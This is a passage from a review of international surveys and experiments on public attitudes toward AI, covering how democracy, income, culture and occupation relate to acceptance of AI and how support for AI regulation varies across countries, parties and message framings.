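In *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025), a working paper from Hungary's Institute of Economics, Kiss and Rosa-García compared 47 countries using the KPMG survey by Gillespie and colleagues. They used an ordinary regression, not a multilevel model, to relate each country's average attitudes toward AI to its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10.

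The table shows how much each attitude changes when a country scores one point higher on democracy. "AI literacy" combines knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and the share of people with training in it.

| Attitude | No controls | Demographics, education and income | AI literacy | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 (not significant) | −0.046 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
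| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.093 (not significant) | −0.051 | −0.044 (not significant) |

People in more democratic countries accept and trust AI less, but adding all the controls removes 61% to 75% of this association. With those controls, the difference is modest. A country five points more democratic, roughly the distance from a hybrid regime to a full democracy, would score 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on 1-to-7 scales of acceptance and trust.

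The results for acceptance and trustworthiness hold up well in other checks. Two other democracy indices gave similar results, as did democracy scores from 2017, so the pattern can't be due to recent AI having weakened democracies. It also persisted when the researchers dropped China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which looked like outliers. But Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are rich autocracies, which help to separate wealth from democracy, so dropping them also removed some of the most useful evidence.

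The full model has 11 predictors for 47 countries, or about four countries per predictor. It explains 92% of the differences in acceptance, but much of that comes from AI literacy, which the same survey measured. If people in some countries give higher ratings to everything, those countries will look both more knowledgeable and more accepting.

Controlling for education may also hide part of democracy's effect, if democracy leads to more schooling and schooling makes people more critical of AI.

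Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to unexplained decisions from their government may be less bothered by unexplained decisions from a machine. They could not test this, and the same pattern would appear if people were afraid to criticise a government project. Still, democracy's link with acceptance survives more controls than any other national explanation here. It is less certain that democracy also makes people more worried, because none of the three outcomes measures concern.

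### Income and education

When Kiss and Rosa-García added democracy to their regression, the gap in attitudes between emerging and advanced economies shrank by 35% to 40%, and with further controls it became small or insignificant. Rich countries tend to be democratic, so democracy may explain part of the apparent effect of income, or vice versa.

*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) tested several of these characteristics in 31 countries. The acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In countries with more education and higher incomes, people were less likely to say they understood AI, trusted it or expected it to change things. Democracy and being Western also predicted fewer positive views, alone and in combination with the other characteristics. A sample of 31 countries is too small to establish which characteristic matters most.

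The data come from a 2023 Ipsos survey of 22,816 adults, conducted online in every country surveyed except India (*AI is making the world more nervous*). Some of the apparent effect of national income may therefore reflect which people answer online surveys in poorer countries.

Education has opposite associations with attitudes to AI within and between countries. In Rice and Wu's data, more educated people were significantly more favourable to AI in ten of the 20 economies and significantly less favourable only in India. But Howell found that more educated countries were less favourable. Inferring from the national figures that schooling makes people suspicious of AI would be an ecological fallacy. It is more likely that more educated countries differ from others in some other way that affects attitudes to AI.

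Income alone can't explain the differences either. In 2019 and 2020, 78% to 83% of people in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore thought AI was good for society, compared with 43% to 56% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. All eight are rich. Most of the four in Asia are also democracies, which weakens the explanation based on political regime.

More recent surveys disagree about whether people in rich countries are more afraid of AI:

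- Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people in developed countries generally see AI as more of a threat than people in developing countries do.
- A United Nations survey of 21 countries suggests that people in the richest countries use AI more but may trust it less, according to Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025).
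- GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which focuses on Generation Z, found strong concern about AI's dangers among 40% in both India and the United States and 39% in both Indonesia and South Africa, but under 20% in parts of Europe and Asia.

An older survey found the opposite pattern from Howell. In 2021, people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries were more likely than others to say that AI would mostly harm people in their country, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

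Perhaps people in poorer countries are more enthusiastic about AI but no less afraid of it. That would fit most of these results, though not Morning Consult's. The effects of national income, education and democracy are still confounded with one another.

### Individualism

Little statistical evidence so far supports the common suggestion that people in individualistic countries see AI as a threat to their autonomy, while people in collectivist countries judge it by what it does for the group.

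When Kiss and Rosa-García added a measure of individualism to their regressions, democracy still predicted acceptance and perceived trustworthiness. But this test used a smaller sample, because some countries had no individualism score. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) report that a 20-country study by S. Wang included measures of national culture but found that attitudes to AI depended mainly on individual traits such as age, gender and education.

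The third test, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* by Dong, Conway and colleagues, compared fear of AI in six jobs with 11 national characteristics, including individualism, income, religiosity and the rule of law, and found no significant correlation for any job. It did not include uncertainty avoidance.

With 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Individualism may matter, but it has not been shown to matter after accounting for democracy and income.

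### Fear of AI in human jobs

Dong and colleagues proposed that people compare the human qualities a job needs with the ones they think AI could have, and are more afraid when AI falls short. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, matching each sample to the country's population by age and gender. The survey covered six jobs, which were doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist.

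Participants rated how much each job requires each of eight qualities, from 0 to 100, and then how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential. The table works through an invented example of one person's ratings for doctors.

| Quality | A doctor needs | AI could have | Does AI meet the need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 | 30 | No |
| Sincere | 90 | 40 | No |
| Tolerant | 75 | 60 | No |
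| Fair | 80 | 70 | No |
| Competent | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Determined | 75 | 85 | Yes |
| Intelligent | 90 | 98 | Yes |
| Imaginative | 50 | 55 | Yes |

This person's match score is 4 out of 8. Someone with the same view of AI who thought a doctor needed only 25 points of warmth would score 5. In the study, each extra match was associated with about 1 point less fear on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is crude because missing the required fairness by 10 points counts the same as missing the required warmth by 50.

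Match scores explained only 0.4% of the differences in fear between individual answers, but 40% of the differences between the average answers for each job in each country. Averaging 500 people's answers cancels out most of their individual differences, which makes a weak pattern much easier to see but no more useful for predicting what one person fears.

Much of the 40% reflects differences between jobs rather than between countries. People in all 20 countries feared AI judges the most or second most, and people in 17 feared AI journalists the least or second least. Once the model accounted for some jobs being feared more than others everywhere, the share explained fell to 15%. The model also gives each country its own baseline level of fear, so it is better at explaining why Indians fear AI judges more than AI journalists than at explaining why Indians fear AI more than Japanese people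 do.

In China, Japan and Turkey, where average fear was lowest (below 53 points), better match scores did not go with less fear. Three exceptions out of 20 countries could be due to chance. The score also did not explain why people everywhere were so afraid of AI judges.

Sampling error alone doesn't explain the differences between countries. The researchers created 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample, and the variance in average fear between these was never above 4.2 for any job. The variance between the real countries was 13.2 to 37.1, depending on the job, so a typical country was about 4 to 6 points from the average.

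### Trust in online information

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, used a true multilevel model to study acceptance of AI. Their data came from an online survey in July and August 2023, with 30,994 people in 35 countries after exclusions. Participants said whether they would use AI as a companion, mental-health adviser, doctor or teacher for their child.

| Role | Average across countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
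|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 76% | 51% | 89% |
| Mental-health adviser | 61% | 33% | 86% |
| Teacher | 50% | 25% | 77% |
| Doctor | 45% | 26% | 71% |

The high figure for companions may be misleading because the statement described a companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which many people may have taken to mean an assistant.

Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of accepting AI in every role. The predicted chance of accepting an AI doctor was 30% for people one standard deviation below average trust and 55% for people one standard deviation above. The paper describes the coding of the trust question inconsistently, but its results are always reported with higher scores meaning more trust. People who were optimistic about their own future were also somewhat more willing to accept AI, while loneliness barely predicted acceptance, even of AI companions.

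Women were less willing than men in all four roles. For doctors, the predicted figures were 35% for women and 49% for men, and the gap was almost the same among people with low and high trust.

Adding the individual traits to the model reduced the variance between national baselines by only 28%. For people with identical measured traits, predicted willingness still differed by nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries.

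For some roles the difference may be larger. Based on how much baselines vary between countries, a man with average traits would have about a 67% chance of accepting an AI doctor in a country one standard deviation above the average, and 32% in a country one standard deviation below. Most disagreement is still within countries. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, differences between countries account for about 8% of the variation that the predictors leave unexplained.

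Yankouskaya and colleagues included no national characteristics in their model, so it can't explain the gap that remains. They suggest that people in "tight" cultures, which enforce social norms strictly, are more comfortable with rule-based decisions by machines. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the more willing countries, and France, Sweden and Britain among the less willing. But Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between tightness and fear.

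Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could explain some of the gap, because all four statements were favourable to AI. India and Saudi Arabia were near the top for willingness in this study but also among the three most fearful countries in Dong and colleagues' study, as we would expect if people there tend to choose high ratings on any scale.

### When values predict attitudes

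Rice and Wu found that the same set of traits, including trust, education and support for science, predicted opinions of AI much better in Australia, Canada and Britain than in India or Malaysia. This suggests that a trait can matter more in some countries than in others, a difference that is left out of a model with the same coefficient for a trait in every country.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) investigates this with much newer data. It analyses 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The interviews began in 2024 or 2025 and included a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among those who chose one or the other, 57% said it was good.

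The best predictor was believing that science and technology make the world better. It was among the ten most important predictors in every country in at least some of the repeated tests. A model using 287 survey questions could tell a person favourable to AI from an unfavourable one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without the science question, this fell to 75%. The science question may partly measure the same attitude as the AI question, because it mentions technology, though not AI.

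People's broader values predicted much less. The researchers sorted everyone into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The most favourable group was secular, liberal about private life and distrustful of institutions, and 62% of its members thought AI was good. The least favourable group was religious and socially traditional, and 49% of its members thought so. But in three other groups with many religious people, the figure was about 61%. Group membership explained only 0.7% of the differences in opinion.

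Values were more strongly associated with views on AI in some groups of countries than in others. The researchers sorted the countries into three clusters, again without using views on AI. The table shows the change in the chance of thinking AI is good associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in optimism about science.

| Cluster | Examples | Think AI is good, among those with a view | Association with optimism about science |
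|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 66% | Slightly negative, could be chance |
| Mixed | Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Peru | 57% | +8 points |
| Secular and liberal | Canada, Japan, Sweden, United States | 61% | +14 points |

In most countries, people who are more optimistic about science like AI more. But the religious and traditional countries were the most favourable to AI and the least optimistic about science, so comparing country averages would suggest that optimism about science makes people dislike AI.

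The religious and traditional cluster's lead depends on leaving out people who said they had never heard of AI. They made up about 17% of that cluster, compared with 6% of the secular and liberal one. If we include them, roughly 54% of people in the religious and traditional cluster thought AI was good, compared with 57% in the secular and liberal cluster.

The researchers also trained their model on 23 countries at a time and used it to predict opinions in the one left out. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, it did little better than chance. These are also the four countries where optimism about science had no clear association with opinion. Explanations based mostly on Western samples may not apply there.

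Other values were less consistently associated with views of AI. Secular thinking was associated with a more favourable view in one of the 11 groups, and perhaps with a less favourable view in another. But the groups changed considerably when the researchers altered their method, and the only difference between groups that appeared in every check was how strongly optimism about science was associated with views of AI. The paper is also exploratory, so its more detailed findings need testing on new data.

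### Germany and China

Brauner and colleagues compared Germany and China in more detail, but with a very small sample. The 52 participants in Germany and 60 in China each rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. The researchers recruited participants through friends, colleagues and family, and most were young and well educated.

| Average rating, from −100 to 100 | Germany | China |
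|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 | 4 |
| Benefit | 7 | 22 |
| Overall value | −12 | 20 |

Chinese participants gave risk and benefit about equal weight in their overall ratings (β = −0.46 and 0.48), while Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk (β = 0.72 and −0.34). The Germans were more negative because they saw more risk and less benefit, not because they gave risk more weight.

Only about 11 Germans rated each statement, so results for single statements are unreliable, including the finding that every German who rated the idea of AI knowing people's secrets gave it the lowest possible score. The two groups had almost identical scores on the positive half of the GAAIS questionnaire, so differences between countries may depend on whether researchers ask about AI in general or about particular uses.

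A comparison of two countries can't test any explanation based on national characteristics, however many people take part. Germany and China differ in income, democracy, individualism, language and much else, and each of these differences fits the results equally well.

### Growth, news coverage and office work

The studies above mostly leave out three other national differences that could affect concern about AI. All three are closely related to income or democracy, so leaving them out could make income or democracy look more important than they are.

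Recent economic growth could confound the association between democracy and acceptance of AI. Someone whose family has gone from a bicycle to a car in one generation has good reason to expect new technology to make life better, while someone whose wages have been flat for 20 years may expect the gains to go to others. Many of the fastest-growing countries are poorer and less democratic. If growth raised acceptance with a standardised coefficient of 0.4 and correlated with democracy at −0.6, a regression without growth would give democracy a coefficient of −0.24 (0.4 × −0.6) even if democracy had no effect. That is similar in size to the association of 0.17 to 0.3 standard deviations that Kiss and Rosa-García found after all their controls.

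News coverage also differs between countries. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which Chinese media presented AI as innovative and broadly positive, while German media were more cautious about privacy, fakes and AI's effects on daily life. Another study they cite found that Chinese people who used more media saw more benefits in AI but not fewer risks.

Surveys of individuals are poorly suited to detecting the influence of a country's media. Rice and Wu found that people who followed science news more were only slightly more favourable to AI. But if every newspaper in a country praises AI, people who never read one will still hear the praise from friends and colleagues, and comparing readers with non-readers will miss most of the effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to score the tone of coverage in each country and use the scores as a national predictor.

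The effect of coverage would still be hard to separate from that of democracy, because a free press is part of what makes a country democratic. If people in democracies are warier of AI because their journalists can report its failures, then democracy affects concern through coverage, and controlling for coverage would wrongly make democracy look irrelevant.

Office work is the easiest of the three explanations to study. Rich countries have more of the desk jobs that AI can do, so if people worry out of self-interest, worry would be higher there even if wealth itself had no effect. Unlike growth or press coverage, occupation differs between people in the same country, so researchers can compare thousands of workers instead of 30 or 40 national averages. They could add each person's occupation to a multilevel model and see how far the gaps between countries shrink. If Canadian accountants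 worried as much as Indian accountants, and Canadian farmers as much as Indian farmers, the difference between the two countries would come from the share of people in each job.

Growth and coverage are harder to study this way, but they change faster than income levels, democracy or culture. Repeated surveys of the same countries could test whether worry rises after growth slows or coverage turns negative. Comparing each country with its own past would control for differences between countries that stay constant, including most cultural differences. It would not control for worldwide changes, such as the release of a much better AI system, so the surveys would also need to include countries where growth and coverage had stayed the same.

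## Surveys and choice experiments on regulation

People who worry more about AI are more likely to want it regulated, but many people who worry little also want regulation. Demand for regulation also depends on people's values, and their choice of regulator depends on whom they trust.

### How many people want rules

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, while 91% said it was important to establish guardrails for AI. Making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was supported by 86% and opposed by 9%.

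Some of these supporters can't have been motivated by fear of extinction. Since 86% of adults supported the standards and 73% were concerned about survival, at least 13% supported the standards without being concerned. That is nearly half of the 27% who were unconcerned or gave no opinion. Many may have been thinking of misuse. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

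Other American polls found similar majorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute has a stake in the issue, but its figure is no higher than Quinnipiac's for safety standards.

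Support is also broad in other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, all above the neutral point of 4. The wording may have raised these averages, because some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content.

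Careless answers are another possible problem. One survey question contained a hidden instruction, and 39% of participants failed to follow it, including more than half of those in India. But carelessness doesn't explain why India and South Africa had the lowest support. Even if everyone who failed this check had answered at random, averaging 4, the attentive participants would have averaged about 5.6 in India and 5.5 in South Africa, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 elsewhere.

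Countries' average support for regulation doesn't closely follow their level of concern. Support was highest in China, where earlier surveys found people unusually optimistic about AI. Brazilians were as concerned as Americans in Pew's 2026 survey but slightly less supportive of regulation in this one. Seven countries are too few to show whether more worried countries generally want more rules.

### Which people want them

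In Lundgren and Tallberg's regression, people supported regulation more if they saw AI as a high risk, knew more about AI, or were older, richer or more educated. Support was about 0.6 points higher among people aged 65 and over than among those under 35, and about 0.7 points higher among the most educated than among the least educated.

Gender, occupation and political ideology had no clear association with support in the regression, which controlled for perceived risk. Women worry more about AI than men in most surveys, so they could still be more supportive overall because they see more risk. The result for occupation provides little evidence for self-interest theory, although four broad job categories are a crude measure of whose work AI can do.

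Gallup found in 2025 that only 30% of people who wanted safety rules for AI trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 56% of people who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible.

Greater worry may add little to demand for stricter regulation once people are very concerned, since the two most worried of Rafe and colleagues' four groups were about equally likely to want it.

### Values and perceived benefit

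O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested whether people's values predict their views on governing AI. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme. Most of the students worked in technology. The researchers measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's scales. They also measured risk aversion, a dislike of risks in everyday life, and scepticism of technology, which includes the belief that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable".

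The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. They specified which variables could influence which others, then estimated the strength of each connection. Values and demographics could affect support for AI both directly and through perceived benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scepticism lowers perceived benefit by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived benefit raises support for using AI by 0.6. Scepticism would then reduce support by 0.3 through perceived benefit (0.5 × 0.6), in addition to any direct effect.

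Perceived benefit was much more strongly related to support for using AI than to demand for regulation. The full model explained 47% of the variance in support for use, 24% for "careful management" and 20% for government regulation. Removing the connections from perceived benefit to support reduced the figure for regulation only from 20% to 19%, whereas removing the connections from values instead reduced it to 8%.

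Values predict who wants AI regulated better than perceived benefit does, though most of the variation remains unexplained. The model can't show that values cause these views, because the direction of influence from values to attitudes is an assumption, and a model with different connections might fit the data equally well.

Some of the results contradict cultural cognition theory, which predicts that egalitarians will be warier of AI. Egalitarians saw more benefit in it for themselves and tended to support its use more, as did individualists. The researchers suggest that people may have expected automated systems to be less biased than the hierarchies they replaced.

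In that survey, older and more conservative Americans were less enthusiastic about AI but also less supportive of government regulation. In late 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg found that older people were more supportive of regulation and that ideology was not associated with support. Opinion may have changed, but the surveys also covered different countries and asked different questions. The 2021 question specified regulation "by the government", and conservatives may have objected more to government involvement than to rules themselves.

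The technology students supported using AI more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups were equally supportive of government regulation. The students' views also depended more on the application. They were much more likely than the public to want the government to regulate predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Only 12% of the students worked directly in AI, so the results may not apply to people who build the most advanced systems.

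### Uncertainty avoidance in Europe

Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened members of a national culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, tested whether it makes people see more risk in AI and therefore want more regulation. They combined a November 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries with national scores for uncertainty avoidance, which ranged from 23 for Denmark to 93 for Poland.

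Overall, 58% of people thought that ensuring ethical AI required government intervention, while 18% thought the industry could ensure it without intervention. The table shows how these preferences differed between people with and without a particular worry. The percentages are calculated from the correlations in the paper.

| Worry about AI | Want government intervention: worried / others | Prefer industry to handle it: worried / others |
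|---|---|---|
| Nobody to complain to | 63% / 55% | 15% / 19% |
| Unclear who is responsible | 61% / 56% | 21% / 15% |
| Discrimination | 69% / 50% | 16% / 19% |

All three worries were associated with more support for government intervention, and the association was strongest for discrimination. People worried about unclear responsibility were also more willing to leave matters to the industry. Perhaps they mainly wanted someone to take charge, whereas a person with a complaint wants an authority that can overrule the company.

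The link with national culture is weaker. People in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry that they would have nobody to complain to and that it would be unclear who was responsible. Wilczek and colleagues conclude that uncertainty avoidance raises demand for government regulation through these worries. But they found no overall association between a country's uncertainty avoidance score and support for government regulation, and people in countries with higher scores were somewhat more willing to let the industry regulate itself.

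Even the association with worry rests on very few comparisons. The researchers controlled for five types of media system, each covering two of the ten countries, so the estimate for uncertainty avoidance comes entirely from differences within those pairs, such as France and Italy. Ireland and Britain have identical scores, so they add nothing to the estimate, and most of the remaining evidence comes from comparing Poland with the Czech Republic. The researchers also used ordinary regressions rather than multilevel models, which makes their results look more certain than they are.

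### A choice experiment in seven countries

People who agree that AI should be regulated may disagree about what the rules should do. In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

Lundgren and Tallberg used proposals with three features:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against harm from AI or technological innovation in AI.
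- The authors of the rules were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules applied at either the national or the international level.

Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. They also rated every proposal from 1 to 7. Safety proposals were equally likely to come from governments or firms, and to be national or international, so if people chose them more often than innovation proposals, it must be because of their purpose.

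People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The 56% figure understates how often people chose safety over innovation when offered both, because in about 43% of pairs the two proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

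That is a clear preference, but far weaker than the near-unanimous support in polls. Many of the choices may have been nearly arbitrary, since the proposal shown first also won 56% of the time. Random clicking explains only part of this, because the preference for safety was only slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check.

People had a stronger preference for safety if they saw AI as risky, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Their views on who should write the rules were less closely related to how risky they thought AI was. The researchers randomised the proposals but not people's worries, so the experiment shows that a safety purpose makes a proposal more popular but can't show whether worry makes people value safety.

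The experiment also complicates the finding that educated and better-paid people support regulation more, because they were less inclined to put safety ahead of innovation. The researchers compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points smaller, although its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger.

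The table shows average support for regulation and the preferred version of each feature in the seven countries.

| Country | Support for regulating AI (1–7) | Purpose | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but could be chance | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
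| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

Support for regulation was highest in China, but the preference for safety was weakest there, which suggests that people in China may want the state to manage AI's development more than to restrain it. Chinese participants also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, so their higher support may partly reflect how they use rating scales. The choices between proposals are better evidence, because someone who rates everything highly still has to pick one.

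Across the seven countries, the most popular combination was international safety rules written by governments, and the least popular was national rules written by firms to promote innovation. Even the less popular versions of each feature received average ratings above the midpoint. Most people seem to prefer almost any regulation to none, which gives politicians a lot of freedom in choosing what kind to offer.

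### Trust in the regulator

People can want AI regulated without trusting their government to do it. In March 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust in it. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union, at 54%, than their own country, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

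Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so people were probably judging whoever was in charge as much as the government's technical ability.

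National totals can hide this kind of reversal. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, little changed since 2023. Pew's total also rose only slightly, from 62% to 67%, even though the parties switched positions.

The parties differ much less over whether to regulate at all. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about AI that makes important decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. It found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported requiring such systems to pass a government test before use. A few months earlier, the parties had differed by 18 points on trust in the United States as a regulator.

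Lundgren and Tallberg also found that trust in government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated. However, people who trusted government more had a stronger preference for governments, rather than technology firms, to write the rules. That preference was weaker among people who trusted technology companies, but even they leaned slightly towards government.

People who distrust government don't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves, because they may distrust the companies too. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, Americans' top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth.

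The choice of enforcer could therefore matter as much to a law's supporters as its rules. A Democrat who wants strict testing might oppose a bill that puts a Republican president's appointees in charge of the testing, and a Republican might do the same under a Democratic president. An independent body might avoid some of this opposition.

### When worry goes with support for military AI

Worry about AI doesn't always go with wanting less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

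People who saw more benefit in AI were much more supportive of its military use (β = 0.63). People who saw more risk were also slightly more supportive (β = 0.13), although the researchers had predicted they would be less so. This was true even for the fully autonomous defence system (β = 0.19), the least popular use in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and so don't want their country to go without it while rivals develop it. They also suggest that people who rate the risks highly may simply see AI as important, for good or ill.

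The result could also arise if some respondents habitually chose high ratings, because the questions about risk and about military uses both ran from low to high. That habit would help explain another surprising finding, that people with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

If people worried about AI support its military use because they fear rivals, they might still want a treaty, since it would limit those rivals too. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024.

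### Support when costs are named

Most people still support regulation when a question mentions its drawbacks, but the drawbacks in these surveys are mild. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed development. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

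The Program for Public Consultation had 1,202 participants read arguments for and against regulation, which experts from each side had reviewed. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% supported government tests afterwards. Because everyone read the arguments, the survey can't show how much the objections reduced support. Measuring that requires a comparison group, as in experiments on whether messages change demand for regulation.

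Stricter policies get less support. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, but just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose having companies stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

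Support falls further when safety competes directly with other goals. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, participants chose a safety proposal over an innovation proposal only about 60% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 86% support for safety standards, because the alternative was another kind of regulation rather than no regulation. But it shows that many people who want AI regulated also value the innovation that regulation might delay.

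Even these questions may not include anything that respondents see as a drawback. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and for them slower development is a reason to support regulation. Only about half of adults called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, so the rest may not mind very much if regulation sets back either goal.

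A harder test would name drawbacks that affect people directly, such as higher prices, a tax to pay for inspections or a longer wait for a new medical treatment. A choice experiment could add a monthly cost to each proposal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety purpose makes people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, and each extra $10 a month makes them 4 points less likely. On average, people would then give up the safety purpose to save more than $30 a month. If the real figure were $3, lobbyists could erode support for a safety law much more easily than the polls suggest by linking it to higher bills.

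## Experiments on messages and party cues

Large majorities want AI regulated, but a safety law can't rely on that support if one round of advertising or a speech by a party leader would shrink it. Researchers can test how firm opinion is by showing people a message and seeing whether their survey answers change. So far, people's beliefs about AI seem fairly easy to change, but their support for government action seems harder to shift. Very few studies have tested how opinion responds when a party takes a side.

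### Letting chance decide who reads what

People who read a lot of alarming news about AI may worry because of the news, or they may read it because they already worry. Researchers can't tell which from a survey, but they can from an experiment in which chance decides who reads an alarming article. If they randomly split 2,000 people into two equal groups, the groups will be similar in age, politics and temperament, and in traits nobody measured. If one group reads the article and 66% of its members then want regulation, compared with 60% of the other group, the article is the likely cause, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between groups of that size.

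A single experiment can still mislead, as the failed replications of the studies on thinking about God show.

### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly drawn messages and chose the most and least compelling. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

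On average, messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it did worst "across all demographics". People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Trump voters were among the few groups receptive to messages about weapons.

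This method only ranks the 18 messages against one another, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it moved people. Every group saw messages, so the test can't show that any message raised concern or demand for regulation. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for the mental health theme.

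The researchers have a stake in the answer because they want to mobilise the public behind AI rules, and the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, had already identified jobs and children as promising themes from its own polling that June. Their focus groups also complicate the result for jobs, because participants cared a great deal about employment but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics.

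Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. A simpler explanation is that many people found extinction unlikely.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

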